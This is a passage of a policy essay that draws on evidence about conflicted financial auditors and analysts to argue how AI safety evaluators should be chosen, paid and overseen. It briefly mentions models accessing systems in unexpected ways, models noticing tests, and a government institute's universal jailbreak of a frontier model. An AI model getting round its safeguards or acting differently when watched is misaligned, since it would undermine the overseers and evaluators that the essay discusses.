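The best evidence on these alternatives comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and traditionally the plant hired and paid its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules.

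| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on accuracy | None | A second team repeated some measurements |
| Link between pay and accuracy | None | Bonus for accuracy in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors altered them to make plants appear compliant.

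Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under the old and new systems at the same time, and they were more truthful about the plants that hadn't chosen them. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, not just a few dishonest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

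The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment would work without the central fund or the repeated measurements. AI policymakers who copied only the cheapest change might not get the same results.

### A draw for AI evaluators

Some AI evaluations are harder to check than Gujarat's audits. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions, but good evaluators may disagree in judging whether a model has reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. Many parts of a system card are more like emissions measurements, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. A second evaluator could repeat a random tenth of those tests on the same version of the model, and a large gap between the two sets of results would need explaining.

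The lab shouldn't know in advance which tests the second evaluator will run. This seems technically possible, since MINT describes a recent pilot in which Google DeepMind couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of outside AI safety evaluation probably employs only a few hundred people. There may be just three or four organisations able to test a model for biological risks. Choosing an evaluator at random from three is less impressive than choosing from 30, but it would still stop a lab from always picking the most lenient one.

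Drawing a new evaluator for every model would throw away the benefits of a long contract, because each evaluator would have to start from the beginning. The draw could take place every two years instead. A simple version might work like this:

1. Evaluators with enough skill and security apply to join a pool for each subject, such as biology or cybersecurity.
2. The lab can reject one of them for a written reason, such as a past leak or work for a competitor.
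3. Someone outside the lab draws a name from the rest.
4. The common fund pays the evaluator a fixed fee for two years, half of each year's fee in advance.
5. The lab can correct facts and remove secrets but never sees a draft with the evaluator's conclusions.
6. A second evaluator from the pool repeats some of the tests.

The right to reject one evaluator is a concession, since a lab would probably use it on its toughest critic. But labs are unlikely to give access to an unreleased model to evaluators they had no say in choosing, and allowing one rejection is much better than letting them choose freely. Labs would also have to put their reasons on record. If every lab rejected the same evaluator, that would suggest either that its security is very poor or that its tests are very good.

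The lab would have the most to lose if the draft it sees left out the conclusions, because it would learn them at the same time as its competitors. There should be an exception for urgent dangers. An evaluator who finds that a model will help someone make a weapon should tell the lab immediately, and then record what the lab changed.

Companies could try this on a small scale without a law. Six have promised under the White House Accord to hire outside auditors, and two or three of them could agree to award their next audit contract by lottery.

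## Whether the finance rules worked

In Gujarat, researchers could compare plants under the new audit rules with similar plants under the old ones. American regulators changed the rules for every broker between 2002 and 2005, starting during a market slump, so economists have had to infer the effects from the ratings themselves. Most agree that analysts' ratings became less generous, but there is much less evidence that they became more useful.

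### Before the rules: banks recommending shares they had sold

The best-known study of the old system is Michaely and Womack's *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999). It covers 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, well before the dot-com boom, and 214 "buy" recommendations made within a year of their IPOs. Banks that had led the company's IPO made 112 of these, and other brokers made 102. The table shows the shares' average return minus the return on companies of similar size.

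| Period | Recommended by the bank that sold the shares | Recommended by other brokers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Up to three months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| Up to 12 months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

After a year, the other brokers' picks were ahead of the selling banks' picks by about 18 percentage points, even though a bank that has just examined a company's books should know it better than anyone. Of the 14 biggest selling banks, 12 did better when they recommended companies that another bank had taken public, so they were not simply worse at picking shares.

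The first row of the table suggests a motive, because the selling banks tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want a "buy". Banks also had future business to think about. In surveys, about 75% of executives at companies going public said that a bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in their choice of bank. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, reported in 1992, gave the policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

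Investors seem to have been only partly aware of the bias. Prices rose less when the selling bank recommended the shares, although that difference could be due to chance. If investors had fully discounted the bias, shares recommended by the selling bank should have performed about as well afterwards as those recommended by others.

Agrawal and Chen's *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (2008) used a broader measure of conflict, which included business a bank hoped to win and fees for advice on mergers, and found that investors did discount conflicted ratings. But some investors can lose money even when the market as a whole prices shares sensibly. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, cites a study of the period when banks in the Global Settlement allegedly published biased ratings. The study found that individual investors had lost money to institutions, which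 fits Malmendier and Shanthikumar's finding that small traders took "buy" literally.

### Fewer "buy" ratings

"Buy" ratings fell from 74% to 42% between 2000 and 2003. The rules may have contributed to this, but share prices had also collapsed, and analysts might have become more pessimistic without them.

The timing of one change is stronger evidence that the rules affected ratings. From 9 September 2002, brokers had to publish the percentage of their ratings that were buys, holds and sells. The biggest one-day change in the whole period came on Sunday 8 September, when buys fell from 57% to 53% and sells rose from 8% to 11%, according to the *Joint Report by NASD and the NYSE* (2005). (NASD and the New York Stock Exchange regulated brokers before FINRA.) The banks apparently didn't want to publish the old percentages. They weren't responding to that day's prices, because the stock market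 is closed on Sundays.

Some of the change was just relabelling. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, studied ratings from July 1995 to December 2003 and found that eight of the ten largest banks in the settlement adopted new rating scales around the time of the rules. Before the rules, share prices tended to fall after a "hold" because investors knew it often meant "sell". Afterwards, a "hold" from these ten banks no longer had that effect, but one from other brokers still did. Relabelling helps readers who take ratings literally, even if the analysts' opinions haven't changed.

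Leslie Boni, whose study the joint report also describes, looked at the top and bottom of each bank's own scale and found no such improvement. The ten banks gave their highest rating to between 28% and 40% of shares in the years before the settlement, and to between 32% and 39% in the two years after. Their most negative ratings fell from between 24% and 32% of the total to 19% in 2003 and 13% in 2004. Her figures don't adjust for differences between analysts or the shares they covered, but they suggest that the result depends on how the ratings are counted.

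Madureira provides stronger evidence on the conflict itself than the raw percentages do. Before the rules, the odds that a new rating would be favourable were 50% higher if the bank had recently sold the company's shares. For example, if banks with no such tie gave favourable ratings 60% of the time, banks with one would do so about 69% of the time. This effect largely disappeared after the rules.

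### Were the ratings more informative?

Economists often call a rating informative if the share price moves when it comes out, because that suggests investors learned something. By this measure, the reforms had mixed results. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared ratings from roughly the two years before September 2002 with ratings from then until the end of 2004. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ones became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative.

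A "sell" rating was a shock when analysts almost never issued one. By mid-2003 about one rating in six was a "sell", so each one probably gave investors less new information. Investors also learn less from a "hold" that really means "hold" than from one that everyone knows is a disguised "sell".

GAO reviewed ten studies of the reforms, including this one. Some of them examined more than one question.

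| Question | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did ratings become less optimistic? | 6 | Yes in five |
| Did investors find them more informative? | 4 | Yes in one; the same or less in three |
| Did following them become more profitable? | 3 | Yes in one; generally not in two |
| Did profit forecasts become more accurate? | 2 | One found that investment banks' forecasts got worse compared with others'; one found less overestimation |

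Staff at one fund manager told GAO that research had become more independent but "not necessarily better". That seems a fair summary of the table. The rules targeted an incentive to mislead readers, and there was little reason to expect them to make analysts better at forecasting profits.

A later study of analysts' top picks found that institutions got better recommendations after the settlement but retail investors did not, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

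Investors could at least use the new percentages to judge a broker's recommendations. Barber and his colleagues found that upgrades to "buy" from brokers with the smallest percentage of buy ratings outperformed upgrades from those with the largest by about half a percentage point a month (University of Michigan).

### Banks under the settlement and banks outside it

Every broker had to follow the general rules, but only twelve banks had signed the Global Settlement. Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller compared those twelve with the other brokers, using ratings from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each rating was above or below the median for the same share. If most analysts rated a company "hold" and the bank that had sold its bonds rated it "buy", the gap counted as optimism.

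Before the settlement, both groups of banks favoured their clients. Larocque (2017) reports in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* that this bias later fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks. It had disappeared by 2009. The bias that remained in the first years came from analysts hired before the settlement, while their replacements showed none.

At the other large banks, the bias stayed strong among both old and new analysts. Larocque concludes that the general rules were "largely ineffective" there, which is evidence against relying on rules alone.

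Kadan and colleagues had found more improvement. In their study, a bank's ties to a company no longer made a favourable rating more likely, though analysts with such ties were still reluctant to publish unfavourable ones. Differences between the two studies may explain this. Kadan and colleagues' data ended in 2004 and covered banks that had sold a company's shares. Corwin and his co-authors followed the banks for five more years and also counted bond sales and advice on mergers. A bank could have stopped inflating ratings for the companies it took public while still inflating them for those it advised.

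It is unclear which part of the settlement worked. At about the same time, the twelve banks paid large penalties, had their analysts' e-mails published in newspapers, moved research into separate offices and added chaperones to meetings between analysts and bankers. Larocque's explanation is that being caught once gave banks more to lose from further bias. Madureira had similarly argued in 2004 that a bank with a documented record of misconduct could expect harsher treatment the next time.

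In a study of banks advising on mergers, Wu, Wilson and Wu compared American analysts with analysts in other countries, who went through the same market slump without the same reforms. Optimism fell more in the United States, which supports the view that the reforms had some effect, although the results for the period before a deal were mixed.

Regulators offered weaker evidence. FINRA and the SEC told GAO that the small number of serious violations showed the reforms were working. But FINRA's routine inspections under the research rules fell from 221 in 2005 to 65 in 2010. Inspectors found problems in about 36% of them in 2005 and 35% in 2010. These figures don't suggest steady improvement, though most of the problems were minor.

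Analysts also had motives that the reforms didn't address. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who forecast the profits of other banks, any of which might one day hire them. Their first forecast of the year for a possible future employer was unusually optimistic, and their last was unusually pessimistic, which would make it easier for the bank to beat expectations. This bias grew stronger after the settlement, and analysts who showed more of it were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

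### What the rules cost

NASD and NYSE acknowledged in 2005 that their rules had raised firms' costs and contributed to a fall in research coverage and analysts' pay. Many star analysts left after the settlement ended the link between their pay and banking deals, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact*. Some of them had presumably earned their money by winning deals, so investors may not have missed their research much.

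The loss of coverage matters more, especially for small companies, because losing one firm can leave their investors with a single opinion. Cook points to a 2022 study by SEC staff that confirmed a "shrinking universe of research coverage". According to FreeWritings' *2022 advocate for small business capital formation report presents interesting data* (2022), the SEC's advocate for small business reported that small listed companies were covered by an average of two firms, against nine for large ones.

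But regulation is only one possible cause. More investors now use index funds, which buy every company in an index and don't need an analyst's opinion. This trend was hurting analysts before Europe's unbundling rules, according to Axios' *Wall Street analyst teams are still shrinking* (2021). Cook himself blames "a variety of factors".

Unbundling should be easier to judge, because it began on a known date in January 2018 and directly affected who paid for research. Even so, the studies disagree:

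- ESMA's *MiFID II research unbundling* (2020) examined 8,000 listed companies in the EU from 2006 to 2019 and found no material evidence of harm. More companies were losing all their coverage, but this looked like the continuation of an older trend.
- Risk Control Limited's *The Impact of MiFID II Rules*, a study for the European Commission, found that research budgets and prices fell. Coverage had been declining for years, and for smaller companies the decline sped up around the time the rules began.
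- IR Magazine's *European small-cap coverage increases since Mifid II* (2021) reported a survey in which small European companies had an average of 6.2 analysts, up from 5.7 a year earlier. The largest companies had lost about five each.

The magazine's figure is the least reliable guide. Companies that answer a survey about investor relations are probably those that investors already follow. Small European companies with any coverage most often had just two analysts, both before and after unbundling (ESMA), but this count excludes companies once they lose their last analyst. ESMA's main study was larger and more systematic, but it had only two years of data after the change, and a bank might take longer than that to close a research team.

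Unbundling clearly reduced what investors paid for research and may have reduced the amount of research on small companies. Politicians in Brussels and London acted as though it had done both. The return to joint payment may not undo the damage, because experienced analysts have left the industry and fund managers have built their own research teams, as McCann FitzGerald notes. In Britain, 87% of managers expect clients to fund at least half of their research within two years, but that doesn't show that anyone has hired more analysts.

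### The argument over ending the settlement

The settling banks asked a court to lift their remaining restrictions in motions filed in June and December 2025. According to Ropes & Gray, they argued that a separate regime for a few banks imposed costs without giving investors extra protection. Under the settlement, the SEC would agree to changes unless it believed they were against the public interest, and the agency considered ending the restrictions to be in the public interest (SEC, 2025).

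Five days after the judge approved the change, the Wall Street Journal published a warning from Arthur Levitt, headlined "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again". He thought the general rules weren't enough without the settlement's chaperones.

Two senior SEC officials, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, replied that the settlement had always been provisional. Lofchie's *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement* reports that they called the current rules "broader in scope" and "more enforceable in practice", and accused critics of favouring "nostalgia over progress". Robert Cook of FINRA similarly argued that Rule 2241 covers every material conflict, while the settlement dealt mainly with investment banking, and that the rule stops banks from giving favoured customers research early.

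Both sides cite the analysts who improperly helped their banks compete for a planned IPO in 2014. Levitt's example came from a bank outside the settlement, which suggests that banks without its restrictions misbehave. Cook answered that settlement banks had done the same and that FINRA had punished both groups under its general rules.

Cook's argument is stronger here, but the case doesn't settle much. The analysts broke general rules by helping to win business from a company, whereas Levitt's chaperones were meant to stop bankers from pressuring analysts in private. Cook also notes that regulators never brought a research case under the settlement itself. But in 2010 the court removed most of the settlement's terms that duplicated general rules, so regulators would naturally have used the general rules for the most common offences.

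The study by Corwin and his co-authors is better evidence for Levitt than the 2014 case. It suggests the settlement achieved something at twelve banks that the general rules didn't achieve elsewhere. However, its data end in 2009, six years before FINRA adopted Rule 2241, so it can't show whether the newer rule is good enough. It also can't separate the effect of the chaperones from that of the penalties. GAO's interviews don't help much either. Some interviewees pointed out that bankers and analysts could simply talk outside the office, while two of the monitors who checked the banks' compliance suggested that physical separation reminded staff not to talk.

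In 2012, GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to extend the settlement's remaining terms to all banks, and the SEC agreed to do so. Those terms no longer apply to any bank. Their removal allows a new test. If analysts at the former settlement banks start favouring clients again while those at other banks don't change, Levitt was probably right. Economists will need several years of ratings to find out.

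Supporters of ending the settlement also hope it will lead to more research. SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said the change would "expand the availability of research coverage", in a statement carried by Mondo Visione. A similar text at Markets Media says it is no coincidence that Wall Street has produced much less research since 2004. But firms outside the settlement never had to pay for the chaperones it required, so ending it gives them no new reason to cover small companies.

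The debate is now about Rule 2241. The proposals before FINRA include SIFMA's plan for shorter disclosures. Lofchie would go further and cut back or abolish the rules on analysts' pay and on who decides which companies to cover. In the study of twelve banks, the only package that eliminated the bias included rules on both.

### Lessons for AI safety reports

The evidence is much better for some safeguards than for others.

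| Safeguard | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Publishing the percentages of buys, holds and sells | The biggest one-day fall in buys came just before the deadline |
| The settlement's penalties and restrictions, taken together | Bias towards clients fell by up to 81%, and later disappeared |
| The general rules of 2002–05, taken together | Fewer buys; studies disagree on how much bias remained |
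| Chaperones, separate offices, pay committees, quiet periods and personal certification | None of the studies tested any of these alone |
| Separate payment for research | Lower budgets; disputed effect on coverage |

Publishing a track record, like the one in Northmere's invented conflict statement, is therefore a good place for labs to start. But a lab could respond by relabelling, as Wall Street did, lowering a threshold and then reporting more models as having "reached" it without becoming any more candid. A better measure of success would be whether a lab's verdicts predict what outside testers find after release.

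Corwin and his co-authors' method would also work for some AI tests. Suppose three unpaid evaluators find that a model refuses 90%, 92% and 94% of dangerous requests, while an evaluator paid by the lab reports 98%. The paid result is six percentage points above the unpaid median. A single gap like this might come from a difference in the questions or in the version of the model, but the same gap across 50 tests would be hard to explain that way. Finding 50 tests that several evaluators have run on the same models would be difficult, because labs release far fewer models than banks publish ratings.

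Labs should introduce new safeguards one at a time, instead of all at once as the banks did, so that the effect of each can be measured. One lab could begin with a log of edits and another with personal certification, and the two could swap a year later. The results would be rough with so few labs, but nobody yet knows whether either safeguard changes the content of a report. Expensive safeguards need much more proof than harmless, inexpensive ones such as certification.

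Europe's experience is a warning that expensive rules can reduce disclosure. Investors who had to pay for research separately bought less of it, which led to fewer reports on small companies, an effect that regulators in Brussels did not want. SB 53 requires a lab to publish a report on a new frontier model, but a lab could respond to burdensome rules by making that report much shorter. Anthropic's system cards run to hundreds of pages, far more than the law requires. If every finding needed a signature, a chaperoned meeting and a committee's approval, a lab's lawyers might suggest leaving out findings it didn't have to publish, such as how often a model treats a conversation as a test.

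These costs also fall most heavily on small developers. FreeWritings makes the same point about small listed companies, whose compliance costs mostly don't depend on their size. If the extra procedures cost $500,000 per model, a lab as rich as Anthropic could easily afford them, but a start-up that released four models a year would pay $2 million and might test less or stop publishing optional results.

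Regulators could limit the damage by reserving the strictest procedures for a few important statements, above all the judgement on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The rest of the card would need only the safeguards that take little effort. A tester who noticed something odd about a model could then publish two paragraphs on it without holding a meeting first.

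## Who sets and enforces the rules

FINRA can inspect a bank, fine it and, in the worst case, expel it, so a bank can't simply stop following Rule 2241. No comparable body inspects AI labs, so a lab could adopt all of these safeguards and drop them a year later. Six AI companies have made dated promises to the White House, and a few laws let governments fine labs, but no outsider routinely checks who edited a system card or what a lab paid its evaluators.

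### How FINRA makes banks comply

An analyst who writes stock research for an American broker must register with FINRA and normally pass three exams, which cover the basics of the securities industry, financial analysis and the research rules. The broker must have written supervision procedures and keep its reports and business emails for at least three years. FINRA inspects brokers regularly and can demand documents and testimony at any time.

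FINRA can punish individuals as well as firms. For example, FINRA (2025) fined the Utah brokerage Wilson-Davis $490,000 and one of its managers $25,000 in a case unrelated to research. It also suspended the manager from supervisory jobs for six months and ordered him to pass his qualifying exams again.

The manager and the firm appealed to the SEC, which can overturn FINRA's decisions. Most of FINRA's rules also need the SEC's approval. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling another broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

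Certain convictions, court orders and regulatory findings automatically disqualify a firm, which must apply to remain a FINRA member. Deutsche Bank's American broker had to do this in October 2022, according to FINRA's *In the Matter of the Continued Membership of Deutsche Bank Securities Inc* (2023). It evidently succeeded, because FINRA fined it as a member three years later.

### Deutsche Bank's missing disclosures

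In November 2025, FINRA fined Deutsche Bank $2.5 million for leaving required disclosures out of about 110,000 research reports. The failures went on for 18 years, according to Price (2025) in *Deutsche Bank To Pay FINRA $2.5M Over Research Reports*. The bank neither admitted nor denied them.

Most of the omissions came from one faulty data feed. The feed was supposed to trigger a disclosure whenever the bank expected or wanted banking fees from the subject company. It skipped foreign companies that had no listing on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, or whose American listing wasn't marked as their main one. FINRA (2026) gives these approximate totals:

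| What the reports left out | Share research | Debt research |
|---|---|---|
| Banking fees the bank expected or intended to seek | 90,000 | 9,000 |
| That the company had been a client in the past year, and for what services | 8,000 | 800 |
| That the analyst owned the company's securities | 1,170 | 335 |
| Some of the disclosures in reports covering many companies | None | 172 |

The reports in the last row sent readers to a website for the disclosures, but the site's search found only companies that the bank's share analysts covered. FINRA also found six transactions in which an analyst had traded against their own rating through an account that someone else managed.

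FINRA detected the problem with the feed. The bank had no adequate system for checking that its feeds were accurate and complete. Readers had little chance of noticing, because a report with a missing disclosure looks the same as one with no conflict.

The fine comes to about $23 per report, which is unlikely to deter a large bank. It also followed several earlier penalties. In 2016 the bank's American broker paid $9.5 million for failing to protect unpublished research and for related offences, according to the SEC (2016). It paid another $12.5 million that year for poor supervision of what its staff heard over internal loudspeakers, according to FINRA. It had also signed the Global Settlement in 2004. Either these rules are hard for a bank of that size to follow, or the fines are too small to change much. Still, FINRA's findings concern missing disclosures and a few trades, not ratings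 that analysts didn't believe.

A lab's conflict statement could fail in the same way. Suppose Northmere, the invented lab, compiled its list of payments to evaluators from its head office's accounts and forgot a contract signed by its London office. The omission would be an honest mistake, but nobody outside the company could detect it from the statement alone. An inspector who could compare the statement with Northmere's full accounts might find the missing contract in an afternoon, though regulators took 18 years to find the failure at Deutsche Bank.

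### What six companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC.

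| What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm commitment) | 31 January 2027 |

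The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This priority is sensible after the Hugging Face incident, but it has little to do with whether labs are honest in their system cards.

The Accord has no penalties. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) points out that it isn't legally binding and names no auditors. It also sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly auditor for a small audit, with an end date of the company's choosing.

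Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one auditor might have helped design the controls it was checking.

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues similarly in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. He and Desai would probably both benefit from rules that favoured established audit firms, and such rules might exclude a nonprofit like METR that has no accreditation but knows the models well.

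Their complaint is still fair, and Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes it from outside the audit business. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) says the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight.

Anthropic's arrangements show why a definition would help. It is working with Accenture on evaluations, and since December 2025 the two companies have also had a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's models. A bank would have to disclose a relationship like that. The Accord would not stop Anthropic from choosing Accenture as its auditor, or require it to disclose the partnership if it did.

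### How companies kept their 2023 promises

Many of the same companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each of 16 companies had kept its promises.

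The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons not to publish security details, and most of the commitments didn't require them to publish anything. The evidence also stops at the end of 2024. But the scores do show that nobody had set up a way to check the 2023 commitments, which was a basic weakness.

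Wang and colleagues recommended more precise promises and a public report, perhaps six months later, on what each company had done. The Accord is more precise, at least in part, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor, though it would be harder to tell whether the auditor was any good.

Voluntary promises seem to work best on the companies that least need a regulator. The six highest scorers in the study all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, perhaps because membership encourages good behaviour, or just because large, closely watched companies both join forums and publish more.

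### Fines under the AI laws

California, New York and the EU can all punish a lab that breaks their rules on safety disclosures. The maximum fines differ enormously.

| | Maximum fine | Who enforces the law | How they can find violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Incident reports, whistleblowers and ordinary investigations |
| New York: RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general | As in California, plus a new office in the state's financial regulator that will assess large developers |
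| EU: AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Demands for documents, and its own tests of models, if necessary by appointed experts |

Suppose Northmere has yearly revenue of €10 billion, and an honest report on Heron 3 would delay the launch and cost the company €100 million. The Commission could fine it at most €300 million for a misleading report. Northmere would gain financially from misleading the Commission if the chance of a maximum fine were below one in three. A single Californian fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it, even if certain.

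The example leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the possibility of several violations at once, all of which could cost more than the fine. The SEC and shareholders can also sue a listed company like Anthropic under securities law over misleading statements to investors. But a $1 million limit is too low for a company of Anthropic's size.

There is little enforcement to judge so far because New York's law hasn't taken effect, the Commission has had its powers for four months, and SB 53 is in its first year. The EU has the strongest tools on paper. The Commission can examine a model directly, whereas California's attorney general conducts no routine inspections and depends heavily on labs and their employees to reveal problems.

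### Who would license the evaluators

Several legislatures want private evaluators, often called independent verification organisations, to do some of the inspecting. A government would license them much as FINRA registers analysts. The table draws mainly on *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

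| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Must labs use one? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (passed September 2026) | The state's Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | The state's consumer protection department, for a pilot of up to five | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (passed July 2026) | Nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent of labs | Yes, every year from 2028 |
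| Great American AI Act (federal draft, June 2026) | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Yes, twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill, as introduced in July 2026) | The Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year for very large developers |

California will approve evaluators but won't require labs to use them. Illinois will require labs to use auditors, without any approval process for those auditors. Only the federal proposals combine approval with mandatory use. A separate California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

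Some provisions could make evaluators less careful. In Connecticut, a company that passes may be able to use the result as evidence in a civil case, which gives it another reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The Great American AI Act would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to certify a frontier model, but this exemption would also cover evaluators that were merely careless. An Ohio bill takes a better approach by allowing the state to withdraw an evaluator's licence if the evaluator loses its independence or its methods become obsolete.

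Writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Jim Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late unless labs keep records as they work and the verification is truly independent. An evaluator who arrives every six months and finds no drafts or notes has to rely on what staff remember.

Congress hasn't passed any of the three main proposals that Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes. A revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

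Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe the threshold as a biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. This test would not stop a lab from hiring a lenient evaluator and quoting the result in its advertising, though it may be a reasonable test for blocking a product.

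### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI regulator modelled on FINRA that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had published a similar plan, in which labs would fund a standards body, independent technical experts would review models, and the federal government would oversee the system. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it.

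Such a body would be useful mainly because it could run the common fund that hires evaluators. It could pay well enough to attract people who understand frontier models, and write technical rules faster than Congress. If the law made membership compulsory, the body could also punish a lab that refused to cooperate. Otherwise it would be a voluntary industry group like the Frontier Model Forum.

The danger with a FINRA-style body for frontier AI is that the labs would run it. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 brokers, so even a very large bank is one member among many, while an AI body might depend on half a dozen companies for most of its income. FINRA has also had trouble with industry control. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board. The present public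 majority dates from a 1996 enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor, NASD.

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, concludes that such bodies can have a narrow role but can't replace public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us*, 2026). American courts also limit how much government power Congress can hand to a private body. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive constitutional scrutiny (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). The Alpine Securities ruling suggests that a government agency would at least need the chance to review the body's harshest penalties before they took effect.

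### Licensed private verifiers

Licensing would let several evaluators compete and specialise, and the threat of losing a licence would discipline them. But labs would usually choose and pay their own evaluators, as the Institute for Law and AI points out, so a regulator would have to catch lenient evaluators faster than labs could find new ones.

To strengthen the system, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an outside body decide who qualifies as a verifier, that an arbitrator settle disputes over access to a lab's information, and that verifiers be able to publish a finding of "insufficient evidence". The last idea is useful because a lab that withheld documents would end up with a public statement that nobody could verify its claims, instead of a clean report based on whatever it chose to show.

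The paper also warns that the pool of evaluators overlaps with labs' own staff, so evaluators who share friends and opinions with lab staff might go easy on the labs without noticing. Some of its authors work for evaluation organisations that could gain from a larger market, but this warning does little to promote their services.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would separate the people who write the standards from the auditors who apply them (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). His model is international accounting, where the profession founded a standards committee in 1973 and ran it itself until the SEC refused to recognise its rules. In 2001 a new board took over, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. He notes that more than 140 jurisdictions now require the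 board's standards.

However, the board succeeded because regulators eventually insisted on it, so it isn't really an example of an industry reforming itself. Accounting standards also deal with fairly settled questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to. A standards board could start with rules on pay, access and editing, which don't depend on the science of evaluation.

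### A government evaluator

Government testers don't need a lab's money or repeat business. Gadinis recounts that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) and published the result. A private evaluator under contract to OpenAI might have needed permission to publish it.

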